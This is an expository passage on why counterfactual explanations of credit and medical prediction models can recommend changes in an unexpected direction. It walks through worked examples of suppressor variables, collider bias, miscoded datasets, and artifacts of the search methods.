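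Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, defend using the data's distribution. They show that with the Euclidean distance, counterfactuals for a linear model can lie where almost no real cases occur. They propose treating the query and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population. For normally distributed data, this produces a change along Sw plus a pull towards the population average. The counterfactual may then raise an applicant's unusually low debt, even if debt and income are uncorrelated.

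All these methods take S from the data. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) uses the same kind of distance, but there S⁻¹ represents how hard it is for a person to change two features together. Under that reading, a rise in debt could be part of the easiest route to approval. But the correlation between income and debt across a population does not measure how hard it would be for one applicant to change both.

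### When the model rewards debt at higher incomes

The argument fails at step 1 if the model's response to debt changes sign. Let i be the rise in an applicant's income and d ≥ 0 the debt taken on by someone who has none. Suppose the score is

i + d(i − 1)

and approval requires 3. Each unit of debt changes the score by i − 1. It therefore lowers the score if income has risen by less than 1, and raises it if income has risen by more.

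The applicant could be approved by raising income by 3 and taking on no new debt. But the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance raises income by 2 and debt by 1. The score is then 2 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 3, and the length of the change is √5, or about 2.24. To confirm that this is the minimum, let u = i − 1. A score of exactly 3 requires d = 2/u − 1, so the squared length is (1 + u)² + (2/u − 1)², which is smallest at u = 1.

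Reversing the debt now lowers the score to 2, and the model refuses the applicant. Reversing the income instead lowers it to −1. The counterfactual is therefore irreducible, and its extra debt correctly shows that, at this higher income, the model scores an applicant with some debt above one with none. Extra income here turns debt from a drawback into an advantage, rather than compensating for it.

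The rise in debt is necessary only alongside this particular rise in income. Raising income by 3 would also be enough, and that change is irreducible too. An explainer that minimizes the number of changed features would return that change, which does not show the interaction. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the closest counterfactual raises income by 2.41 and debt by 0.41, for a total of 2.83. Debt still rises, but by less than half as much as under the Euclidean distance.

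The interaction also means that the test result depends on where the test starts. A loan officer might add one unit of debt to the original application, see the score fall from 0 to −1, and conclude that the model treats debt as expected. That is correct at the applicant's present income. But removing the same unit of debt from the counterfactual lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the extra debt raises the score there. The reversal test has to start from the counterfactual because a test at the original application can miss this effect.

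## Why would a trained model reward a change that experts expect to hurt?

A trained model gives higher scores to feature values that accompanied good outcomes in its training records, after allowing for the other features. This association can differ from the effect that changing a feature would have on a person, even when nothing went wrong in training. Sanderson and colleagues used the phrase "inconsistency in model learning" for the rise in debt. The phrase fits best when there are too few records to show whether a feature goes with better or worse outcomes. In most other cases, a model trained on ten times as many records from the same source would respond in the same odd way.

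### Correlated features

The weight of a feature can change sign when a related feature joins the model. Suppose a lender sorts its past borrowers into four groups of equal size:

| Group | Average card debt | Share of credit limit used | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 20% | 87% |
| B | £2,000 | 10% | 90% |
| C | £3,000 | 40% | 85% |
| D | £4,000 | 30% | 88% |

A linear regression on debt alone gives debt a weight of −0.2. Each extra £1,000 goes with 0.2 percentage points less repayment, as a loan officer would expect. When the regression also includes the share of the limit used, it fits all four groups exactly:

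repaid = 90 + 1 × debt − 2 × share used

Here debt is in thousands of pounds and the share used is in tens of percentage points. The weight of debt is now +1.

Both regressions describe the same records correctly. On average, the share used rises by 0.6 units for each extra £1,000 of debt, so the regression on debt alone combines the two effects into 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. The second regression in effect compares people who use the same share of their limit. Among them, those who owe more must have a higher limit, which an earlier lender probably set after judging them safe.

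In this model, a counterfactual that adds £1,000 of debt without changing the share of the credit limit used raises the score by one point. In the reversal test, removing that debt would lower the score by one point. But a person with a £10,000 limit who borrows another £1,000 also uses ten percentage points more of it, so their score falls by one point overall.

The best linear prediction from these two features has a weight of +1, so the model is not inconsistent. More borrowers from the same population would only make the estimate more precise.

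### Suppressor variables

A feature can even improve a model's predictions without being associated with the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a brain recording with two channels. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Statisticians call the second channel a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

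A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from the same paper, the averages of two classes differ only on the first channel. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a more familiar example, in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose follows this rule:

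glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is measured in grams, diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135 after a breakfast containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is 66 per cent. If the breakfast had contained 70 grams and the reading were the same, the probability would be 28 per cent, because the food would account for more of the reading. An explainer could therefore bring the prediction below 50 per cent by adding about four grams of carbohydrate to the patient's breakfast and changing nothing else.

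Eating a bigger breakfast does not prevent diabetes, and carbohydrate has no association with diabetes in this example. The model's predictions of 66 and 28 per cent are still exactly right, because they are the true probabilities under the rule. Even unlimited data would not remove the model's response to carbohydrate, and a model without that response would predict less accurately.

Age can work the same way. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model may have to adjust for age. If blood pressure tends to rise with age, a reading that is alarming at 30 may be ordinary at 70, so a counterfactual could lower a patient's predicted risk by making the patient older.

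Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically how such features affect counterfactuals. They used one informative feature and one suppressor, whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

1 : −c·s₁/s₂

Under Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual changes the features in proportion to these weights, so it changes the suppressor unless the correlation c is zero. In Wilming and colleagues' example, where c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor moves 1.01 units in the opposite direction for every unit the informative feature moves.

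A counterfactual based on the Mahalanobis distance would not change a pure suppressor, because the suppressor's covariance with the score is zero. This counterfactual would look more sensible to an expert, but it would not show that the model uses the suppressor.

Non-linear models can also rely on suppressors. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) approximate a non-linear model with a linear one near the query, then transform the linear model's weights to reduce the importance given to suppressors. It is uncertain how much suppressors matter outside constructed examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary considerably between fields.

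### Unrecorded treatment

Records can also make a harmful condition look helpful when they leave out what people did about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system, which learned simple rules, predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

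In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care was very effective. The neural networks, which were the most accurate models in the study, had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients, mainly because nobody could tell what else of this kind they had learned.

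Logistic regression also gave asthma a protective weight, so the result was not specific to one learning method. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so people can inspect each part. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with those conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care.

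A counterfactual for a high-risk patient could therefore add a history of asthma. This would correctly describe both the model and the hospital's death rates, as long as asthmatic patients kept getting intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, likewise says that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". Using the model to send them home would remove the treatment that keeps their risk low. More records from the same hospitals would confirm the pattern, and calling the model inconsistent would direct attention to the training when the problem is how the hospital plans to use the predictions.

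In this case, the missing treatment is a consequence of the asthma, whereas confounding in the strict sense involves a common cause. For example, a secure job that the lender knew about but did not record could lead both to larger loans and to regular repayment. Larger loans would then look beneficial in the records even though they did nothing to help repayment.

### Selected records and the obesity paradox

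A feature's direction can also reverse because of which people end up in the records. Suppose half of all applicants have high debt and, independently, half have good references, which the lender reads but does not record. If the lender approved everyone, these percentages would default:

| | Good references | Poor references |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 5% | 20% |
| High debt | 10% | 35% |

Suppose high debt makes default more likely, whether a borrower's references are good or bad. A lender approves everyone with low debt, but approves people with high debt only if their references are good. Among the approved borrowers, 12.5 per cent of those with low debt default, compared with 10 per cent of those with high debt. A model trained on their repayments would associate high debt with a lower risk of default.

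That is correct for approved borrowers but wrong for the applicants the model will assess. To fix this, the lender would need repayment records for the people it turns down, or a record of the references. Adding data on more approved borrowers would not help.

Approval is a collider in this example, meaning that debt and references both influence it. Looking only at approved borrowers creates an association between the two that does not exist among applicants, and the resulting error is called collider bias.

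Medical researchers have debated whether the same mechanism explains the "obesity paradox". Several studies found that among people with a chronic disease such as diabetes or heart failure, obese patients were less likely to die early. Obesity is one cause of diabetes, so diabetic patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause, which may be more dangerous than obesity. If so, obesity looks protective only because the patients without it are at higher risk for another reason.

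Sperrin and colleagues concluded that collider bias was unlikely to be the main explanation for the obesity paradox. Viallon and Dufournet (2016), in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?*, object that this group's calculation overlooks obesity's effect on who gets diabetes. They use the same simple model, with obesity, diabetes, early death and one other factor that affects both diabetes and death. For some settings of this model, obesity increases early deaths, yet obese diabetics die early less often than other diabetics.

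The size of the bias depends on what one wants to know:

- *What would happen to today's diabetics if none of them had ever been obese?* Some would never have developed diabetes, so the true effect of obesity can be far from the association in the records.
- *What does obesity do to people who would have diabetes either way?* Here the bias is typically smaller, and Viallon and Dufournet accept most of the reasoning of Sperrin and colleagues. They still found particular settings in which the direction reverses.

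These examples prove that collider bias could produce the whole paradox, but they don't measure how much of it collider bias causes in real patients. Some researchers have proposed biological explanations instead. If one of them is right, a model that scores obesity as protective among diabetics reflects a real effect.

The same problem can arise without any selection of records if one of the model's features is a collider. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose risk of diabetes rises with body mass index. They then estimated the importance of body mass index alongside two measures of blood sugar, which both depend on body mass index and diabetes. A high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes. If two patients have the same raised blood sugar, the heavier one's weight accounts for part of the reading, as breakfast did in the earlier example, so diabetes is a less likely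 explanation. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

The same paper also includes real data on protein concentrations. The protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the protein being predicted, but its importance became mixed or even negative once the other proteins were taken into account. Collider bias is a plausible reason, because the accepted causal diagram contains several colliders between the two proteins, though the true effect is harder to check here than in a simulation.

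### Thin data

"Inconsistent" is a fairer description when a model's response reflects chance features of its training sample. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the contribution of age to the risk score rises from zero at 70 to 0.35 at 86, stays high, and then drops above 100. A counterfactual for a 99-year-old could therefore lower the predicted risk by adding a few years. The dataset had very few patients over 95, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the model mildly overfitted, learning chance patterns in their data. They also mention another possible explanation, that people who live past 100 have unusually favourable genes.

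The same curve has a sudden jump in risk at 86, which might come from the model or from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. More data can settle such cases if it includes enough people in the sparse region, but another 10,000 patients in their sixties would do little to improve the estimate of risk at 101.

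Thin data can also leave a feature's direction open across its whole range. Suppose that debt and the share of the credit limit used have a correlation of 0.98, and that both are in units of their standard deviation. Compare two models:

- Model 1: score = −0.5 × debt − 0.5 × share used
- Model 2: score = 0.5 × debt − 1.5 × share used

The difference between the two models' scores is debt minus share used, which is close to zero for almost everyone. The scores have a correlation of 0.98, so a modest dataset may give no good reason to prefer either model. But if debt rises by one unit and the share used stays the same, the first model lowers the score by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.5. Whether a counterfactual includes a change in the wrong direction could therefore depend on which model the training happened to produce.

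Here, the sign of debt's weight depends on the few people whose debt and share used differ noticeably, whereas in the table of four groups the data fixed it as positive. In a linear regression, the variance of the estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two features. At r = 0.98, the lender needs about 25 times as many records to estimate the weight of debt as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

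Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when many models have nearly identical accuracy but make conflicting predictions about the same cases (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026). The "Rashomon set" is the collection of models that perform about equally well. One model in the set might refuse a loan that another would grant, which gives the applicant grounds to question the refusal.

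Models in this set can also differ in the reasons for their predictions. The review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that they often give conflicting importance to the same features, and that a counterfactual found for one model often fails on another. The two-model example shows that equally accurate models can differ on whether a feature helps or hurts, but the review's findings don't show how often this happens.

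One way to check whether good models disagree about a feature is to plot each model's response to it. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) does this with partial dependence, which sets a feature to a given value for everyone in the data and averages the predictions. If the curves diverge, the data do not determine the feature's effect. In an example on the energy efficiency of buildings, *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) found close agreement, with 90 per cent of the best model's curve for surface area inside the confidence intervals for the whole set of models.

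However, agreement between models has limits as evidence. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors* treats consistent curves as strong evidence for a stable feature of the underlying phenomenon, but when several kinds of model agreed about asthma, the stable feature was how hospitals treated it. The averages can also hide a reversal that affects only some people, as when a model rewards debt at high incomes and penalises it at low ones.

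### Wrong or misleading codes

Sometimes the model responds sensibly and the column's label is wrong. This may be true of the anonymised columns in the Credit Approval data, but nobody outside the bank can check. Researchers have been able to check the German credit data, which describes 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975 and has appeared in a great many credit-scoring studies. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), a corrected version, warns that the widely used version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information".

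The corrections come from a 2019 report by Grömping. According to the summary in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021), 11 of the 20 features needed changes.

| Feature | Problem in the widely used version |
|---|---|
| Foreign worker | Swapped labels, so that 96.3% of borrowers appeared to be foreign workers instead of 3.7% |
| Checking account, credit history, savings, property, housing | Labels assigned to the wrong codes |
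| Personal status and sex | Single men and women who are not single share a code, so the borrower's sex is unrecoverable |
| Instalment rate, years at present address, number of loans, number of dependants | Numbers that look like amounts but only identify a range |

In the old data, a counterfactual that changed "foreign worker" from yes to no actually described a change from no to yes. When a counterfactual lowered the instalment rate from 4 to 2, those values were not percentages of income. Neither mistake would affect a model's accuracy, because changing the labels doesn't change the numbers or the predictions.

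The corrected labels for the checking account give an order that a lender would expect. In the training data of Szepannek and Lübke, 45 per cent of borrowers without an account defaulted, compared with 40 per cent of those with an overdrawn account and 11 per cent of those who had at least 200 marks in it or received their salary there. (The default rates are high because the dataset deliberately includes extra bad loans.)

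A code can also mislead when it is technically correct. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients have a heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody measured it or the staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A counterfactual could thus lower a patient's predicted risk by changing the heart rate from 150 to 0. A doctor would take this to mean that the patient's heart had stopped, but in this data a 0 indicates that the patient looked well enough not to need a recorded value.

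These models are consistent. Adding more records with the same codes would not change the result, but describing the columns correctly resolves the contradiction without retraining.

### Wrong expectations

Even when the labels are correct, a feature may not be related to default in the way experts expect. In the corrected German data, 46 per cent of borrowers who owned real estate defaulted, against 21 per cent of those with no known property. Szepannek and Lübke saw no plausible business reason for this and left the feature out of their model. The bank may have been less strict with property owners in other respects, as in the example with references, or owning property may really have gone with riskier borrowing at this bank in the 1970s. The default rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

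The explanation is clearer for a second model, which Caruana and colleagues trained on records of 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, as one would expect if visits are a sign of illness, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week, so they were already getting regular care. More visits therefore don't always mean more risk, and a counterfactual that adds many visits would reflect a real difference between groups of patients. Advising a patient to visit more often would still be a mistake, because the visits are a proxy for a particular kind of care.

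An expectation can also hold for most people and fail for a subgroup. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age among patients without cancer. For patients with cancer, the term that combines age and cancer is highest for the youngest and declines with age. Caruana and colleagues attribute the decline to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Someone who expected risk to rise with age in every group might mistake the decline for an error.

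In credit, an expectation about one quantity can fail because an action also changes another. Suppose someone owes £2,000 on one card and nothing on a second, and each card has a £5,000 limit. Closing the unused card sounds prudent, but it raises the share of the total limit in use from 20 to 40 per cent. The model fitted to the four groups of borrowers would take off four points, although the debt is unchanged. A counterfactual that kept the second card open, or added a third, would seem to recommend the wrong change only to someone who expected fewer cards always to be better.

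In each of these examples, the model may be following a real pattern that more data of the same kind would strengthen. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that models can use complex patterns people don't yet know about, so an expert may reject a correct explanation. This doesn't justify trusting every surprising response, since the records supported the asthma rule just as well. The dialysis and asthma patients both had low predicted risks because of the care they were getting, and working that out required knowledge of the hospitals.

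## When does the search method, not the model, produce the odd change?

The search method is responsible for a wrong-direction change if the model would have given the desired decision without that change. This happens when an explainer stops before it reaches the closest counterfactual, or when it also selects for other properties, such as variety or resemblance to real cases. Another explainer, run on the same model and query, might return no odd change.

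### Leftovers from an unfinished search

In the earlier example, the score is income minus half of debt. If an applicant needs one more point, an explainer that starts from random values might begin with income up by 2 and debt up by 1. This raises the score by 1.5, so the model already approves. If the explainer stops there, its counterfactual includes extra debt from the random start, even though that debt lowers the score. A longer search would have moved debt back, because that brings the counterfactual closer to the original applicant. GradCFA also starts from random values, but its closeness term can return a feature to the applicant's original value.

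Random sampling can also leave unnecessary changes in a counterfactual. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced Growing Spheres, an explainer that needs no data apart from the query. It draws thousands of random points in a thin shell around the query, has the model classify them, and widens the shell until some point gets a different decision. That point differs from the query in every feature, so a second step resets features to their query values, starting with the smallest change, and stops as soon as the original decision returns.

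That stopping rule can leave a useless change in place. Suppose each unit of income adds 2 points, each unit of debt takes away 0.25, and the applicant again needs 1 point. A sampled point with income up by 0.7 and debt up by 0.8 gains 1.2. Growing Spheres resets income first because it changed less. This loses the approval, so the method stops without trying to reset debt, which would have raised the score. With only two features, thousands of samples would probably include a better point. With dozens of features, random points cover the possible directions so thinly that even the nearest approved point usually contains arbitrary changes.

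Laugel and colleagues accepted this kind of result. They wanted to learn about the classifier, "whether or not the observations generated as explanations are absurd".

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, measured how many unneeded changes various explainers make. As in the reversal test, they restored each changed feature on its own and counted a change as unneeded if undoing it left the decision the same. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset that records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, Growing Spheres and the explainer of Wachter and colleagues both averaged about 6.6 unneeded changes per counterfactual. A search that found the closest point, under a distance that adds up feature by feature, would make no unneeded changes for any model, so these changes come from the search. The count ignores the direction of each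 change, so it includes unneeded changes that an expert would welcome.

Rewarding variety, as GradCFA does, can also lead to unneeded changes, but it doesn't have to do so often. DICE, an explainer designed to produce varied sets of counterfactuals, averaged only 0.6 unneeded changes in the same test.

### One rejected borrower, three explainers

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared Growing Spheres with two other explainers. One was the method of Ustun and colleagues for linear models. The other, described below, looks for realistic cases with the help of an autoencoder. The paper's supplement prints what each explainer recommended to a 36-year-old with three dependants, whom a model trained on Give Me Some Credit had rejected:

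| Feature | Query | Growing Spheres | Ustun and colleagues | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | 4.00 | 4.08 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Debt ratio | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
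| Credit lines and loans | 3.00 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Property loans | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Growing Spheres changed all eight features, so its second step either stopped immediately or did not run. It treated each feature as a number that can take any value regardless of the others, so it produced 2.77 late payments and a negative number of property loans. It also raised the debt ratio, the share of credit in use and two of the three counts of late payments.

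The method of Ustun and colleagues returned whole numbers, but its suggested change had the borrower paying one to two months late less often and two to three months late more often. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this a logical inconsistency. It probably comes from the linear model rather than the search. The method discards any change that disagrees with the sign of the feature's weight, so the rise from 0 to 2 in payments 60–89 days late suggests that the model gave higher scores for such payments. The three late-payment counts measure closely related behaviour, and the weight of one feature can change sign when related features are in the model.

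If so, the rise from 0 to 0.25 under Growing Spheres may have helped too. The rise in the debt ratio is more likely to be a leftover, but the table is not enough to confirm this. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed the method of Ustun and colleagues to move the debt ratio only downwards, so its column does not show whether a higher ratio improves the model's score. Changing 0.24 back to 0.19 and running the model again would show whether the rise is a leftover, but the supplement gives no scores for partly reversed versions like this.

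### Searching only among realistic cases

The 2020 comparison distinguishes two goals. A *sparse* counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the desired decision. A *data-supported* counterfactual is the nearest such input that could also occur in the population, meaning its probability under the distribution of real cases is above zero. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so an explainer has to estimate it.

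The autoencoder method comes from Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a record into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a full record from them. After training both on real records, the explainer works in four steps:

1. It compresses the query.
2. It draws random points around the compressed query, in widening shells.
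3. It decodes each point into a full record and asks the model to classify it.
4. Among the records that get the desired decision, it returns the one whose compressed form is nearest to that of the query.

The decoder has learned from real records, so it tends to produce plausible combinations. The user also specifies what kind of number each feature is, which prevents negative counts. But these steps don't measure how far a feature has moved in its own units, or check whether the change was needed to alter the model's prediction.

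In an artificial example from the 2019 paper, the data form three clusters in two dimensions, and the model approves a point if its second feature is above 6, whatever the first feature is. For points in the lower right cluster, the sparse explainers change only the second feature and end in an upper right corner where no data exist. A data-supported counterfactual has to end in a cluster that the model approves, so the first feature must change as well. If that feature were debt, whether the counterfactual raised or lowered it would depend only on where the approved cluster lies. In the *CARLA* benchmark of Pawelczyk and colleagues, REVISE, another explainer that searches in an autoencoder's compressed space, made 9.5 unneeded changes per counterfactual on Give Me Some Credit, nearly every feature in the dataset.

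In the printed example, the autoencoder's changes all go in the expected direction. Late payments fall to zero because borrowers the model correctly approves mostly pay on time. If those borrowers also typically had larger debts, the same method could have added debt.

A data-supported counterfactual is also at least as far from the original case as the sparse one, and Pawelczyk and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that it is at most twice as far. That upper limit cannot hold in general. For example, if real cases exist only around 0 and around 10 on some scale, and the model approves everything above 1, a rejected applicant at 0 is about 1 away from the nearest approval but almost 10 away from the nearest realistic one. In their experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues measured distance by how many percentiles of the population each feature moved. The autoencoder's recommendations were further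 away on both datasets, whether the researchers added up the shifts or took only the largest.

The extra distance gives some protection against a change of model. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, a set of 8,291 applications for home-equity credit. They generated counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others with similar error rates, a case of predictive multiplicity. The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often than those of the two sparse methods for almost every model. The exception was on HELOC, where the autoencoder did slightly worse when counterfactuals generated for a random forest were tested on linear models. When HELOC counterfactuals generated for a linear model were tested on random forests, all the methods did poorly, with only about 4 to 14 per cent of counterfactuals remaining valid.

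The advantage plausibly arises because sparse counterfactuals stop just past one model's decision boundary, which may lie elsewhere in another model, while data-supported ones lie among people whom most models approve. This makes the full set of changes more dependable for a person who follows it. It does not show that each change helps, because every model could approve a counterfactual that includes an unneeded rise in debt.

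### Routes through dense data

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that a counterfactual should be both realistic and reachable from a person's current situation. For example, they would not advise a low-skilled applicant to double their salary without a feasible way to do it. Their explainer, FACE, builds a network that links each real record in the dataset to nearby records. A link has a higher weight if it is longer or if fewer records lie around its midpoint. FACE then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the query to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a sufficiently dense region.

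One version of FACE looks for the path with the lowest total weight, where the weight of each link is its length times −log(p) and p is the estimated density at the link's midpoint. With natural logarithms, a link of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 where p is 0.5 and 3.0 where p is 0.05. If people with higher incomes mostly have larger debts, a link that raises both therefore has a low weight, while one that raises income and reduces debt has a high weight. These weights would be the same even if the model penalised debt heavily, because FACE uses the model only to assess the destination.

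Density measures how common a position is, and a common position can do people no good. It also comes from a snapshot of different people, so a chain of records with steadily rising income and debt does not show that anyone moved along it, or that borrowing helped them do so. FACE can enforce an expected direction of change only if the user supplies a rule that removes links going the other way. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "essential" for a useful counterfactual, and give the example that age can only rise.

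Because FACE ends at a real record, it also copies another person's values for every feature that no rule has fixed. In the *CARLA* test, it averaged between 8 and 9 unneeded changes for the neural network. Poyiadzi and colleagues tried FACE only on artificial points and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a zero into an eight through a smooth series of real images. They did not establish how well its routes match the changes people really make.

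### Approvals where there are no data

Explainers that ignore the data run the opposite risk, because they may suggest changes that lead to kinds of applicant absent from the training records. The model has to classify every possible input, including these, and it may approve some of them for no good reason. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, give the example of telling a customer to earn a negative amount of money.

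Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, define the problem through connections to the training data. A counterfactual e is *justified* if there is a training case a such that:

- the model classifies a correctly and gives it the same decision as e, and
- a continuous path runs from e to a without crossing the model's decision boundary.

Otherwise e is *unjustified*. It lies in an isolated pocket of approval that contains no correctly approved training case.

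To measure the risk, they sampled points around each query, as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other decision. They then checked which sampled counterfactuals were connected to such a training case by a chain of closely spaced points that all got the same decision.

| Dataset | Model | Queries with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share of nearby counterfactuals |
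|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | Random forest | 37% | 7% |
| Boston housing | Random forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston housing | Support vector machine | 29% | 6% |
| Criminal reoffending | Random forest | 81% | 27% |

The pockets are common, but explainers do not always return counterfactuals from them. Laugel and colleagues ran three explainers on the riskiest queries, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results ranged from 63 per cent on the iris data to 100 per cent on the housing data. On the reoffending data it was 94 to 98 per cent, although that dataset had the most pockets. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanation* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) reports that the numbers also depend heavily on the learning algorithm, and that explainers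 can reduce the risk by looking further from the query.

A pocket can easily produce a wrong-direction change. Suppose a random forest approves applicants within a small range of modest incomes and unusually high debts, though no such applicants appeared in training. If that pocket is closer to the query than the main region of approvals, the closest counterfactual raises debt. The model contributes to this result because it responds to the extra debt, as the reversal test would correctly show: restoring the original debt would take the applicant out of the pocket and lose the approval. The search also contributes because it selected the approval with the least support in the data.

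Laugel and colleagues point out that logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals. The same is true of any model that is monotone in all its features, provided it correctly approves at least one training case a and the features can vary continuously. If every feature is coded so that raising it never lowers the score, we can start from an approved counterfactual e and raise each feature that is lower in e than in a, and the model will still approve. We can then lower the features that are higher than in a until they match. Every point in this second step is at least as high as a in every feature, so the model approves it too. An unjustified counterfactual therefore proves that the model is not monotone in at least one feature.

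A justified counterfactual gives no such assurance. Every counterfactual for a logistic regression is justified, even one that includes a useless rise in debt.

### The dispute over adversarial examples

Attackers also look for regions where a model's approval is unreliable. The same search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to err. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought it often describes an impossible case and uses a less suitable distance measure. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their results can be.

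Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what the inputs mean to people. A reader can make sense of a change in income but not of a change to thousands of pixels.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues against treating the two as the same concept. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also notes that a model whose inputs are meaningful to people can still be attacked. For example, an applicant might get a loan by falsely declaring two more pets.

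The argument from the perfect classifier is convincing about the definitions, but it gives an explainer little help. Applying the criterion to a counterfactual with more debt requires knowing whether the altered applicant would repay, and that applicant does not exist. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label. The criterion can be checked in the obesity data because the labelling rule is known. There, the model misclassified the counterfactual with a body mass index of 17.5 as normal, although losing 48 kilograms is not a slight change. An explainer with access only to the model's outputs cannot determine whether a counterfactual is misclassified, even from the direction of the change.

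### True statements with idle parts

One could object that none of these counterfactuals is wrong. If the model approves the altered applicant, it would have approved the original applicant with those values, regardless of how the explainer found them.

A counterfactual explanation can be true even if it includes changes that did nothing to win the approval, but readers will still take each change as part of the reason.

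Freiesleben illustrates this with two altered versions of a loan applicant, both of which the model approves. One is the closest counterfactual. The other is identical except that gender is also changed, which makes it slightly more distant. Gender has no effect on the prediction here, but a woman who received the second version would conclude that she had been refused for being a woman. Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual other than the closest shows only what would be sufficient for a different decision, not what was necessary.

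Choosing the closest counterfactual rules out such changes under some distance measures but not others, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Requiring the explanation to be irreducible rules them out whichever measure is used.

Whether an idle change is a fault depends on what the counterfactual is for. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish explaining why a model made a decision from recommending what a person should do, and they designed their comparison for recommendations. A data-supported counterfactual with more debt may accurately describe a typical approved borrower, which could be a sensible target for someone whose debts will grow with their income. But the extra debt doesn't help explain why the bank refused the loan.

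## What changes when features cause one another in the real world?

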